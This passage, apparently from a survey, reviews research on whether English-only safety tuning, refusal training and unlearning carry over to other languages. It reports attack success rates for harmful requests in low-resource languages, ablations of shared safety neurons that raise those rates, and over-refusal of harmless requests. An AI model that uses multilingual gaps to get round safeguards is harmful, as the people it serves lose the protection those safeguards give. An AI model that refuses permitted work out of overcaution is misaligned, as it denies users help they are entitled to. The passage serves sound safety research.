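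Li and colleagues compared retrieval accuracy with the percentage fall in expected maximum toxicity after English DPO. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if they show no linear trend, was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 in the smaller BLOOM, 0.66 in the larger BLOOM and 0.78 in Llama 2. They do not report it for Llama 3 or Aya-23.

The correlation is positive in all four models, which is encouraging, but the estimates are imprecise. With 16 languages other than English, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.90. All four correlations fall inside that interval, so the differences between the models mean little.

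Even that interval is probably too narrow, because related languages are not independent evidence. In mGPT, the seven Romance and Germanic languages with the largest reductions in toxicity also had the highest retrieval accuracy. A cluster like this can produce a strong overall correlation even if retrieval accuracy doesn't predict the reduction in toxicity within the cluster or among the other languages.

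Retrieval also measures the similarity of whole sentences, not of their toxicity. A model might match a Hindi threat to its English translation because both mention a neighbour and a knife, even if it represents hostility differently in the two languages. A more direct test would calculate the average difference between the model's representations of abusive and neutral sentences in each language, then compare the directions of those differences across languages.

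### Web text as a rival predictor

Neplenbroek and colleagues looked for the same relationship in newer models and mostly did not find it. They used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings rather than values. Their predictors included the similarity of sentence representations to English and each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which they used as a stand-in for undisclosed pretraining data. They also measured subword overlap, the share of a tokenizer's word pieces that a language has in common with English.

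In the table, a negative value means that languages with more of the attribute had larger reductions in toxicity.

| Model | Sentence similarity | Share of web text | Subword overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | −0.67 | −0.60 | −0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.14 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.08 | −0.44 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.29 |
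| Aya 23 | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.35 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Sentence similarity was a good predictor only in the base version of Gemma 2, and in Aya Expanse its correlation had the opposite sign from the one expected. The correlation for the share of web text had the expected sign in every model except Aya Expanse. Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that the share of web text is the better predictor. They say its correlations outside the Aya models lie between −0.6 and −0.4, but their own figure for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 is −0.30.

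They also report these correlations as statistically significant at the 1% level, which is hard to reconcile with a sample of only 16 languages. At that size, a rank correlation needs a magnitude of at least about 0.63 to be significant, and only the −0.67 for sentence similarity in Gemma 2 meets that threshold. The advantage of web text over similarity therefore depends more on a consistent sign across the Gemma and Llama models than on any single result.

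Linguistic relatedness did not explain the differences. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared each language with English by family, geography and syntax and found no significant correlation. Dutch, for example, is closely related to English and was among the languages that benefited most in mGPT, but detoxification worked poorly for it in the newer models.

The Aya models may be exceptions because their developers deliberately trained them on 23 languages, which would make a language's share of the web a poor guide to how well they handle it. Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried each language's share of the Aya Collection, a multilingual dataset used to train these models, but that was no better a predictor (−0.10 for Aya 23 and 0.08 for Aya Expanse).

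The two teams' results conflict less directly than they seem to, because Neplenbroek and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between sentences and their translations rather than retrieval accuracy. Suppose Hindi sentences each have a similarity of 0.90 to their English translation but 0.95 to an unrelated English sentence. Their average similarity is high, but retrieval fails because it picks the unrelated sentence. If sentences in another language have a similarity of 0.60 to their translations and 0.30 to all other English sentences, retrieval succeeds despite the lower average. The two measures can therefore rank languages in opposite orders.

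The studies also measured outcomes differently. Li and colleagues used the percentage fall in toxicity, whereas Neplenbroek and colleagues used the change in the score itself, which can be larger just because a language started with more toxic output. They also discarded continuations in the wrong language. Nobody appears to have calculated retrieval accuracy for the newer models, so the original predictor might still work for them.

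### Separating the amount of text from alignment

A model trained on more Hindi text usually also learns to represent Hindi more like English, so this similarity, called alignment, tends to rise with the amount of text. Even Li and colleagues' result fits both explanations, because the languages that benefited least in mGPT also had the least pretraining text.

Statistical adjustment can't do much with so few languages. Write $r_{ab}$ for alignment's correlation with benefit, $r_{tb}$ for text's correlation with benefit, and $r_{at}$ for the correlation between alignment and text. The correlation of alignment with benefit after adjusting for text is

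$$r_{ab \cdot t} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{at}\, r_{tb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{at}^2)(1-r_{tb}^2)}}$$

If $r_{tb}$ were 0.65 and $r_{at}$ were 0.8, mGPT's $r_{ab}$ of 0.73 would give an adjusted correlation of 0.46. With 16 languages, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.79, so alignment might contribute a great deal or nothing.

Adjusting for alignment could also mislead. If having more text in a language improves alignment, and alignment makes English tuning work in that language, then the amount of text causes the benefit even though it predicts nothing more once alignment is known. The amount of text might also matter in other ways. For example, Perspective API may recognise abuse better in languages with more online text, which would make detoxification in those languages look more effective than it was.

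Both explanations predict weaker transfer to languages with little training text, so the distinction matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding which languages to check most carefully. If alignment is the cause, a developer could train the model on translated sentence pairs to bring its representations of Hindi closer to those of English. If the amount of text matters for other reasons, the model may need much more ordinary Hindi text.

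A controlled experiment could separate the effect of shared representations from the effect of the amount of Hindi training text. Researchers would train several otherwise identical small models, half on a little Hindi and half on a lot. Within each half, some models would also learn to give translated sentences similar representations, while the others would see the same sentences without that objective. Researchers would then apply the same English DPO to every model and have Hindi speakers rate the output. If shared representations drive transfer, the models with the extra objective should become less toxic in Hindi than the others that saw the same amount of text.

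A test needing less compute could use existing models. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracks how much concept neurons overlap between languages across BLOOM's pretraining checkpoints. Running English DPO on each checkpoint would show whether detoxification in Hindi improves with overlap or simply with more training text. The test could separate these explanations only if overlap rose unevenly during pretraining, because the amount of Hindi the model has been trained on grows with every step.

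## English harmlessness tuning and harmful requests in other languages

English DPO can reduce insults in Hindi by making hostile words slightly less likely everywhere. The model doesn't have to classify the prompt, because this small change does little harm after a polite sentence. Refusal is harder because the model must distinguish a request for a threatening letter from a request for a friendly one, and then decline the first instead of writing the letter.

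### Refusal as a conditional change

*MetaSteer* described DPO as adding a roughly constant vector to the model's final state. For refusal, the size of the shift has to depend on the prompt $x$:

$$h(x) \approx h_0(x) + g(x)\, r$$

Here $h_0(x)$ is the state before tuning, $r$ is a shift that leads to a refusal, and $g(x)$ should be close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for harmless ones. In this simplified description, English examples teach the model when to refuse in English, but the model has to compute the right value of $g$ for Hindi requests without being tuned on any Hindi examples.

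Suppose $g$ switches from 0 to 1 when an internal measure of harm exceeds 1. The request for a threatening letter scores 1.5 in English and 0.8 in Hindi. The model refuses in English but writes the letter in Hindi, even though the Hindi score is more than half the English one. In detoxification, a shift half as strong in Hindi would still remove some of the abuse. Partial overlap between languages can therefore give partial detoxification but no refusal. Real models don't have a sharp threshold, but a single reply usually either helps with the request or doesn't.

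The model can also refuse harmless requests. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will decline to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program.

### Counting harmful answers

Suppose a model receives 200 harmful requests in Hindi. It refuses 150, gives harmful answers to 20 and gives garbled answers to 30. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, is 20/200, or 10%.

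Garbled replies count as safe. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Shen and colleagues found that models follow instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources, so a low rate of harmful replies in such a language may partly reflect incompetence. A refusal in English also counts as safe, whatever the language of the request. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%, so researchers also need to test harmless requests.

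### Early evidence from mixed preference data

The first broad evidence on preference tuning across languages came from toxicity tests. *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, by Jain and colleagues, contains 425,000 prompts in 17 languages. Models tuned on general English preference data wrote less toxic continuations in many of these languages.

The training data was mixed, as it was for the tuned versions of Llama 2, so this result cannot be attributed to harmlessness tuning alone. The test measured toxic wording, not whether the models helped with harmful requests.

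### English refusal pairs in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested refusal more directly. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers 14 categories of harm, including fraud and violent crime, in 12 European languages. Language models wrote the requests separately in each language, so requests in different languages share categories but not exact wording. The test set has 1,400 further requests per language. Two guard models classified the answers, and GPT-4o-mini decided the cases where their labels differed.

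Before tuning, the altered Llama 3.1 models, which had 8 and 70 billion parameters, rarely refused anything. The table gives average attack success rates in percent for two groups of languages. The better-resourced group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the other is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Model and test languages | Before DPO | English pairs only | Pairs in all 12 languages | All except English |
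|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, better-resourced | 59.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 8B, less-resourced | 59.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| 70B, better-resourced | 67.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 70B, less-resourced | 68.7 | 9.1 | 0.8 | 2.9 |

English-only tuning eliminated most harmful answers in both models, but the larger one still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests (about 277 of 1,400) and 13.5% of Slovak ones, compared with less than 0.1% of English ones. Training on all 12 languages reduced the Slovenian rate to 1.5% and the Slovak rate to 0.7%. The categories of harm were the same in every language, so the differences between languages can't be due to harms missing from the English data. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only alignment does not ensure safety in other languages.

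The smaller model's results fit this conclusion less well. Its average over the 12 languages was 2.5% after English-only tuning and 3.5% after tuning on all of them, although Krasnodębska and colleagues call the second setting the best for both models. Each model had only one training run per setting, so a difference of one percentage point may not be repeatable.

Language switching may explain part of the small model's success. After English-only tuning, its language consistency dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model almost always stayed in the language of the request. The small model may have learned to refuse in English, which counts as safe on the test, while the large one kept writing Slovenian and sometimes complied. Krasnodębska and colleagues also found that enforcing language consistency could make the 8B model less safe, which is consistent with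 this explanation.

The same study also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which had an attack success rate of at most 2% and nearly always replied with the same English sentence. This prevents harmful help, but it is a poor answer to someone who writes about suicide in Slovenian and may not read English.

Training on all 12 languages instead of English alone also increased the data from 2,889 pairs to 34,668, so some of the 70B model's improvement might have come from the extra pairs rather than the extra languages. For the 8B model, Krasnodębska and colleagues controlled for this by training on one language at a time, always with the same number of pairs. Training on English gave the lowest average attack success rate, 2.5%, followed by French at 3.5%. Latvian gave the highest, 20.8%. In seven of the 11 other languages, English pairs worked better than pairs in the language itself. For example,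 the attack success rate in Latvian was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training.

This advantage may depend on what the models had learned earlier. The unaltered 8B release had an attack success rate of only 2.0% in the better-resourced languages. English DPO may have restored a partly intact multilingual ability to refuse, which would be easier than teaching refusal to a model that had never refused anything. Starting from a base model would be a stricter test of zero-shot transfer.

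English-only tuning barely affected the 8B model's general knowledge. Its average score on multiple-choice exam questions in 11 languages was 52.35% before tuning and 52.36% afterwards. But exam questions seldom look dangerous, and none of the training pairs rewarded the model for answering a harmless request, so these scores are weak evidence about unnecessary refusals.

### Safety neurons that languages share

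If a model uses the same internal parts to refuse in English and Bengali, strengthening those parts in English should help in Bengali. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked for such parts in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. It calls them safety neurons, but they are rows and columns of the attention matrices, not the feed-forward neurons in the explanation of toxicity.

The safety neurons for each language are the units that mattered much more for 802 harmful requests than for 1,000 ordinary ones. A shared safety neuron is one found in both English and another language. Languages with more shared neurons tended to have lower attack success rates, but languages with more training text would also tend to have lower rates, whether or not shared neurons were the cause.

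A causal test provides stronger evidence. On AdvBench-x, a set of harmful requests translated into several languages, disabling the shared neurons raised the attack success rate in languages other than English from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen3 and from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed the rate by less than half a percentage point.

Shared neurons therefore contribute to refusals, but so do others. When Zhang and colleagues disabled all the safety neurons they had found for each language, the rate rose by 26 points in Qwen3 and 37 in Llama. These averages include English, so the two tests aren't exactly comparable, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the claim that other languages rely strictly on the English-aligned neurons.

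In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from single units to the connections between them. Their safety pathways link feed-forward neurons in adjacent layers if the neurons tend to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one alters the next. Disabling the pathways shared with English raised the attack success rate on AdvBench-x from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama and from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3. Disabling random pathways again had almost no effect.

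The Qwen3 result is hard to interpret. Disabling the shared pathways alone raised the rate more than disabling the full set that contains them, which raised it to 82.7%. Because the pathways' effects are not additive, the size of the increase is a poor measure of how much of the model's refusal behaviour depends on the shared ones.

### English refusals with and without translations

Both teams then used their findings to make models safer by freezing most of each model and training only the units they had linked to refusal in English. The training data combined English requests and refusals with translations into the other languages. Both teams used supervised fine-tuning, so the models imitated refusals instead of learning from preference pairs.

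Each team also ran a version without the translations. The table gives average attack success rates in percent, including English. MultiJail is another translated set of harmful requests.

| Trained units and model | Test set | Before | English only | English and translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety neurons, Gemma 2 9B | AdvBench-x | 7.8 | 42.9 | 0.3 |
| | MultiJail | 10.9 | 23.5 | 1.6 |
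| Safety neurons, Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-x | 15.6 | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| | MultiJail | 19.9 | 21.7 | 8.8 |
| Safety neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench-x | 30.2 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| | MultiJail | 31.5 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| Safety pathways, Gemma 2 9B | AdvBench-x | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| | MultiJail | 12.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Safety pathways, Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-x | 22.8 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| | MultiJail | 15.2 | 23.4 | 8.3 |

Adding translations helped in every case. Tuning on English alone lowered the rate in six of the ten comparisons and raised it in four. It made Gemma far less safe in one study and clearly safer in the other. The teams trained different parts of the model at different learning rates and tested somewhat different languages, so it is unclear why their results differ.

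The increase for Qwen3 in the last row is also uncertain. In another table from Miao and colleagues, which covers two more languages, the untuned model's rates are 14.4% on AdvBench-x and 28.1% on MultiJail. Compared with those values, English-only training would have helped on both tests.

A mathematical argument by Miao and colleagues suggests why translations make the outcome more reliable. Let $u_E$ be the gradient of the training loss on English refusals, meaning the direction in which changing the weights increases that loss fastest, and let $u_H$ be the gradient for Hindi. Training moves the weights a small step, of size $\eta$, against $u_E + \alpha u_H$, where $\alpha$ is the weight given to Hindi examples. The Hindi loss then changes by approximately

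$$\Delta L_H \approx -\eta\,\big(u_H \cdot u_E + \alpha \lVert u_H \rVert^2\big)$$

With English-only data, $\alpha$ is 0, so the effect on Hindi refusals depends on whether the two gradients have a positive dot product. Suppose $u_E$ is (1, 0) and $u_H$ is (−0.2, 0.5). Their dot product is −0.2, so the English step makes Hindi refusals slightly less likely. If Hindi examples have equal weight, the second term adds 0.29, which outweighs the −0.2, and the Hindi loss falls.

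Thus English and Hindi can share units and still pull them in different directions. Miao and colleagues found that English and the other languages were more closely aligned on shared pathways than on random ones, and that languages with more pretraining text were generally better aligned. But they measured differences in activations, so the result supports the argument only indirectly.

### DPO baselines and languages left out

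Zhang and colleagues also report results for ordinary DPO, averaged over English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali. In Gemma 2 9B, the attack success rate fell from 3.4% to 2.7% on AdvBench-x but rose from 10.2% to 11.0% on MultiJail. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 28.2% to 4.1% on AdvBench-x and from 29.4% to 12.1% on MultiJail. Zhang and colleagues don't state which languages the DPO pairs were in, so these results aren't evidence for or against English-only tuning.

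Miao and colleagues report the same DPO results as the other paper, to the second decimal, for every language the two have in common, so the two sets are not independent. The starting values differ, however. Before tuning, Llama's rate in Bengali on AdvBench-x is 72.9% in one paper and 40.1% in the other, though both report 8.8% after DPO. DPO seems to have helped Llama in Bengali, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

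Both teams tested zero-shot transfer by leaving one language at a time out of the training data. When Zhang and colleagues left out Bengali, Llama's rate in that language still fell from around 70% to 13% on AdvBench-x and 15% on MultiJail. Miao and colleagues left out five languages in turn and found smaller improvements in all of them for Gemma, which was safer to begin with.

Refusal can therefore spread to a language with no training examples. But these models were trained on English and several other languages together, which favours this spread more than training on English alone. Training on the same request in Korean, Thai and English may help a model respond to the request's meaning instead of its English wording.

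### Weak ties to English in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, which are further from English and less well represented in training data than most of the languages above. They examined released models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and did no tuning themselves. The models' developers had done most of their safety training in English.

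Their method compares average internal states. For English, they subtract the average state for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a vector $r_E$. The same calculation for another language gives $r_L$. The share of the English vector that the other language reproduces is

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_E \cdot r_L}{r_E \cdot r_E} = \cos(r_E, r_L) \times \frac{\lVert r_L \rVert}{\lVert r_E \rVert}$$

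For example, if $r_E$ is (2, 0) and $r_L$ is (0.1, 1.5), the retained share is 5%. The model separates harmful from safe prompts in both languages, but mostly along different directions.

At layer 16, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six. For Hausa, it was 1.0% in Qwen2.5 and −1.6% in Llama. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Native speakers who read the models' output also found that Llama refused harmful Swahili requests comparatively well.

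The team thought local forms of expression might be part of the problem, so native speakers rewrote the literal translations to fit local culture. The two versions gave almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. This agreement is less informative than it looks because both calculations subtract the same average for safe prompts. Any other difference between the safe and harmful prompts, such as topic or length, would appear in both vectors and make them more similar. It could also affect the comparison with English.

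Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They measured the models' internal states without changing them, so they can't show that a low retained share causes harmful answers. Tokenization is another possible cause, because the models split Amharic words into many small pieces, which may distort those states before refusal becomes relevant.

Some failures clearly had nothing to do with garbled language, such as a harmful answer Mistral gave in fluent, grammatical Swahili. The team also calculated how likely the models were to produce any of a list of standard refusals, which averaged about 1%. This measure misses refusals worded differently, and the figure is hard to judge without the same measurement for harmful English requests.

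### Whether the two accounts conflict

Studies of shared neurons suggest that refusals in other languages depend on parts of the model that English also uses. Oppong and colleagues find that some languages barely reproduce the English pattern. Both can be true, because refusals in a language can depend on its connection to these shared parts even when that connection is too weak to produce refusals often.

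In the earlier example, the model refuses when its measure of harm exceeds 1, and the English request scores 1.5. Suppose the same�request scores 1.1 in Korean and 0.05 in Hausa. Disabling shared units could push the Korean score below 1, which would show that Korean refusals depend on those units. It would hardly affect the response to the Hausa request, since the model was already complying. Training on translated examples could raise both scores.

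The choice of languages fits this reading. Swahili is the only one of the four African languages that appears in either study of shared parts, and the only one with a substantial retained share in any model. Even in Swahili, a retained share of 27% may offer little protection, since Miao and colleagues report that untuned Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 49% of Swahili requests on AdvBench-x.

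Oppong and colleagues contrast their results with Wang and colleagues' (2025) finding that the refusal direction is universal across safety-aligned languages. The results may differ because languages in which a model has had some safety training can share the English refusal direction, while those in which it has had none may not. Similarly, the Qwen team's English toxicity features worked worst in Amharic.

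The methods differ too much to settle the question. One team studied attention, another feed-forward layers, and the third the residual stream that both feed into. A better test would measure the retained share for Korean, Bengali and Hausa in one model, strengthen the English refusal direction while the model processes requests in each language, and count how many more harmful requests it refuses. If refusals increased as much in Hausa as in Korean, the refusal mechanism would work in Hausa and the problem would be in recognising harm.

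### The cost to harmless requests

Safety tuning can also make models less helpful, more so in some languages than in others. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four released models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with copies altered to remove their refusal behaviour. They used harmless questions that sound sensitive, like the one about the Python process, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful.

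They define the safety cost of a language as the share of comparisons won by the altered copy. A check on three of the models, with 450 comparisons per language, gave these values:

| Language | Safety cost, judged by GPT-5-mini | Safety cost, judged by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Chinese | 35.8% | 35.3% |
| Thai | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| Korean | 44.3% | 41.8% |

A value of 50% would mean that the two versions were equally helpful. In this check, the judges preferred the safety-tuned model in all four languages, so "cost" is a slightly misleading name. The more useful result is that this advantage was smaller in Korean and Thai than in English.

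The side effects were clearly larger outside English in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, but more even across languages in Llama 3.3. Qwen3 had small side effects in some languages, but Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety behaviour that failed to activate, which also left users less protected. Most languages other than English had both larger side effects and a smaller reduction in harmful answers. Chinese had almost the same reduction as English, but larger side effects in most models.

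Unnecessary refusals explained most of the gap on the hardest set of questions. On the other two sets, there were almost no extra refusals in most cases, yet the gap remained. When both versions answered, the judge most often preferred the altered copy for giving more usable information or covering more of the topic, so counting refusals would miss this loss.

Yoon and colleagues tested whether removing a model's refusals harms its other abilities more in some languages than in others. On ordinary tasks, the effect in other languages differed from the effect in English by less than two percentage points on average. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese substantially agreed with the automatic judge.

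In a smaller experiment, their most relevant to English-only tuning, they trained two versions of the base model Qwen3-8B-Base on 60,000 multilingual instructions. One version then received 20,000 more multilingual examples with no safety content, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and 39.5% to 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. English safety data reduced helpfulness most in English, the reverse of the pattern in most of the released models.

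The two versions differ in the language of their last 20,000 examples as well as in safety content, so safety training may not explain the whole difference. A small downside in Thai could also have two explanations. The model may have learned to tell harmful Thai requests from harmless ones, or its English safety training may have had little effect on Thai. Attack success rates for both versions in each language would show which explanation is right. In the second case, Thai speakers would avoid the downside only because they had received less protection.

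## Whether English-only unlearning removes knowledge in other languages

Unlearning has to meet a stricter standard than refusal, because no question in any language should bring out the forgotten knowledge. In English-only unlearning, the forget set and the retain set are both in English.

The results so far depend heavily on which language the model learned the facts in. If it learned them from English text, English-only unlearning can remove them from its answers in many languages. If it learned them in another language, or in several at once, English-only unlearning often leaves most of them retrievable.

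### Training a model to forget

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards, so each step makes the texts in the forget set less probable. Researchers usually add ordinary training on the retain set to protect everything else. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\big[\ell(x \mid \theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\big[\ell(x \mid \theta)\big]$$

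Here $F$ is the forget set, $R$ is the retain set, and $\ell(x \mid \theta)$ is the model's loss on text $x$, which is the negative log of the text's probability. This combination is also called gradient difference.

The forget term has no lower limit. Each tenfold cut in the probability of a forgotten text, such as from 0.5 to 0.05, reduces the objective by 2.3. Training can therefore continue until the model writes nonsense. To prevent this, Lu and Koehn stopped training if the quality of the model's answers about real news dropped by more than 20%.

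Negative preference optimization, or NPO, pushes less hard as the model forgets. It resembles DPO without a preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

With $\beta = 1$, the loss starts at 1.39, when both models give the answer the same probability. It falls to 0.19 when the answer is a tenth as likely as at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. Reducing the probability further barely lowers the loss.

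Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used DPO with a version of "I don't know" as the preferred response and the true answer as the dispreferred one. This teaches the model what to write instead of the fact, which makes it less likely to invent something. But it is close to training a refusal, which can leave the knowledge in the model.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, disrupts the model's internal states. It trains the model so that forget texts produce a meaningless state at one chosen layer, while retain texts produce the same state as before:

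$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the residual stream at the chosen layer, and $h_0(x)$ is its value before unlearning. The vector $u$ is a random direction, $c$ sets how far the state moves along it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain texts. After unlearning, later layers receive noise instead of the information they would normally use. Training on English could disrupt the model's answer to a Hindi question about the same fact if the question produces a similar state at that layer, but the loss does not require that similarity.

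### Hazardous knowledge and its stand-ins

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The paper that introduced it also introduced the unlearning method RMU. After successful unlearning, a model should do little better than guessing on WMDP but as well as before on ordinary exams. Researchers could directly test whether English-only unlearning carries over to Hindi by removing the knowledge using English texts and then asking the WMDP questions in Hindi.

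All the multilingual experiments below use stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, such as fake news, invented people and recent public events. The most common stand-in is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which has 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, train it to forget between 1% and 10% of them, and check which questions it can still answer.

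Because the authors are invented, the model's earlier training data can't include facts about them, so the researchers control the language in which it learns each fact. They can also train a reference model without any data about the authors in the forget set. An unlearned model should behave like this reference model.

Researchers have less control over how a model learns hazardous knowledge than over how it learns facts about invented authors. The same hazardous fact may appear in many pretraining documents and several languages, and the model's developers may not know which ones. Facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may also be easier to remove. Success with invented authors is therefore only weak evidence that English-only unlearning would work on the hazardous knowledge in WMDP, while failure is stronger evidence that it would not.

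### Fake news learned in different languages

Lu and Koehn inserted a false claim into the abstract of each of 100 real news stories. One story describes an exhibition of AI art in New York, and its false version adds that some of the works contain subliminal messages. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to expand each real abstract into 100 articles and each false one into 20. They then trained one copy of Llama 3 8B for each of nine languages (English, German, French, Russian, Chinese, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian), using the real articles in English and the fake ones in that language.

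Each model answered 100 questions about the fakes in all nine languages, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers contained the false claims. The fakes spread unevenly across languages. When a model had learned them in Hausa, they appeared in 82 answers to Hausa questions but in at most 11 in any other language.

English unlearning eliminated 94% of the fake answers across all the question languages in the model that had learned the fake information in English. In the models that had learned it in another language, the outcome depended on how the question was asked. The table gives the change in the number of fake answers for those models. The well-resourced languages are German, French, Russian and Chinese, and the low-resource ones are Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian.

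| Language of unlearning | Questions in English | Questions in the fakes' language | Other well-resourced languages | Other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | smaller falls, some rises |
| The fakes' language | +11% | −97% | little change | −84% |
| 20 other languages | +30% | not given | +25% | +117% |

Fake answers fell by 90% in English. In the language in which the model had learned the fake information, they fell by 55% early in training and then stopped falling. A developer who tested only in English might therefore conclude that the model had forgotten the fake information.

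When asked about a fake in a well-resourced language, models often replied in English or in the language of the question. In low-resource languages, their replies more often included the language in which they had learned the fake. From this, Lu and Koehn conclude that models answer questions in well-resourced languages with knowledge that has already moved between languages, which English training can affect, while questions in low-resource languages trigger knowledge still tied to the original text.

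Some of the large percentage increases in the table may start from very low numbers. An increase of 117% could be a rise from 6 fake answers to 13. Lu and Koehn argue that unlearning in 20 other languages pushed the fakes into the remaining ones. They also describe translating only the forget articles, so the retain articles apparently stayed in English. A model could then lower its loss by making text in the 20 languages less likely in general, without learning to tell fake news from real news. This might explain why the forgetting didn't spread, though not why fake answers became more common elsewhere.

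When half the articles used for unlearning were in English and half were in the language of the fake information, nearly all the fake answers disappeared in every language. To use this approach, however, a developer has to know which language the model learned the information in.

### Invented authors learned in one language

Xiang and colleagues varied the training language more systematically. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each translation and on the English original. They then made each copy unlearn two authors. They used a language-inference model to check whether the copy's answers meant the same as the true ones, which gives a score from 0 to 100.

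The table shows the results for questions in the language in which the model had learned the facts. The last column comes from a separate test before unlearning and gives the improvement in answers to English questions when the model was told to reply in that language instead of English.

| Language of learning | Score before unlearning | Change after English unlearning | Change after unlearning in the same language | Gain from replying in the language of learning |
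|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −90 | – |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −95 | +33 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | +33 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −90 | +20 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +11 |

Unlearning in English removed over half of what the model had learned in Turkish, a little under half of what it had learned in German, and almost nothing it had learned in Russian or Chinese. The facts were the same in every language, and unlearning them in the language they were learned in worked well each time, so the weak results for Russian and Chinese can't be due to the facts being unusually hard to remove.

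Xiang and colleagues attribute the differences to script and language family. Turkish and German use the Latin alphabet, like English, while Russian and Chinese do not. They report that transfer is strongest between languages that share both script and family, such as English and German. But the fall was larger in Turkish, which is unrelated to English, than in German. The margins of error for the two languages overlap (8 points either way), so the experiment doesn't show which benefits more.

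The last column provides a more direct explanation. The model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored only 11 on English questions, but it did much better on the same questions when told to reply in Turkish. It could evidently retrieve the facts when asked in English but struggled to express them in English. Both these gains and the effects of English unlearning were larger for Turkish and German than for Russian and Chinese, and the two were moderately correlated (0.50) across all the language pairs tested.

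For facts learned in English, scores in the other four languages fell from 10–15 to 4–10 after English unlearning. This agrees with Lu and Koehn's favourable case, although there was little knowledge to remove in those languages.

### Facts learned in several languages

A widely discussed fact probably appears in a model's pretraining data in more than one language. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this case in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. They trained three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B) on facts about TOFU's fictional authors in six languages at once, using three sets of languages that each included English. They then used SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO without a reference model, to make the models forget 10% of these authors.

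To measure what was left, they compared the probability of the correct answer in three models:

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

Here $p_{FT}$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities before and after unlearning, and $p_O$ is the probability in a reference model that was not trained on the forgotten authors. If $p_{FT}$ is 0.90, $p_O$ is 0.20 and $p_U$ is 0.69, then $R$ is 0.70, so 70% of the access gained in training remains.

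Skow and colleagues stopped unlearning once at least 95% of this access was removed in the language used for training. They trained on each of the six languages separately, and in eight of the nine models, English removed the most access in the other five. English-only unlearning still left 64% to 77% of the access in those languages. In the ninth model, unlearning in Indonesian worked better than in English and left 44%. These figures come from one training run per model, so small differences between languages may not be reliable.

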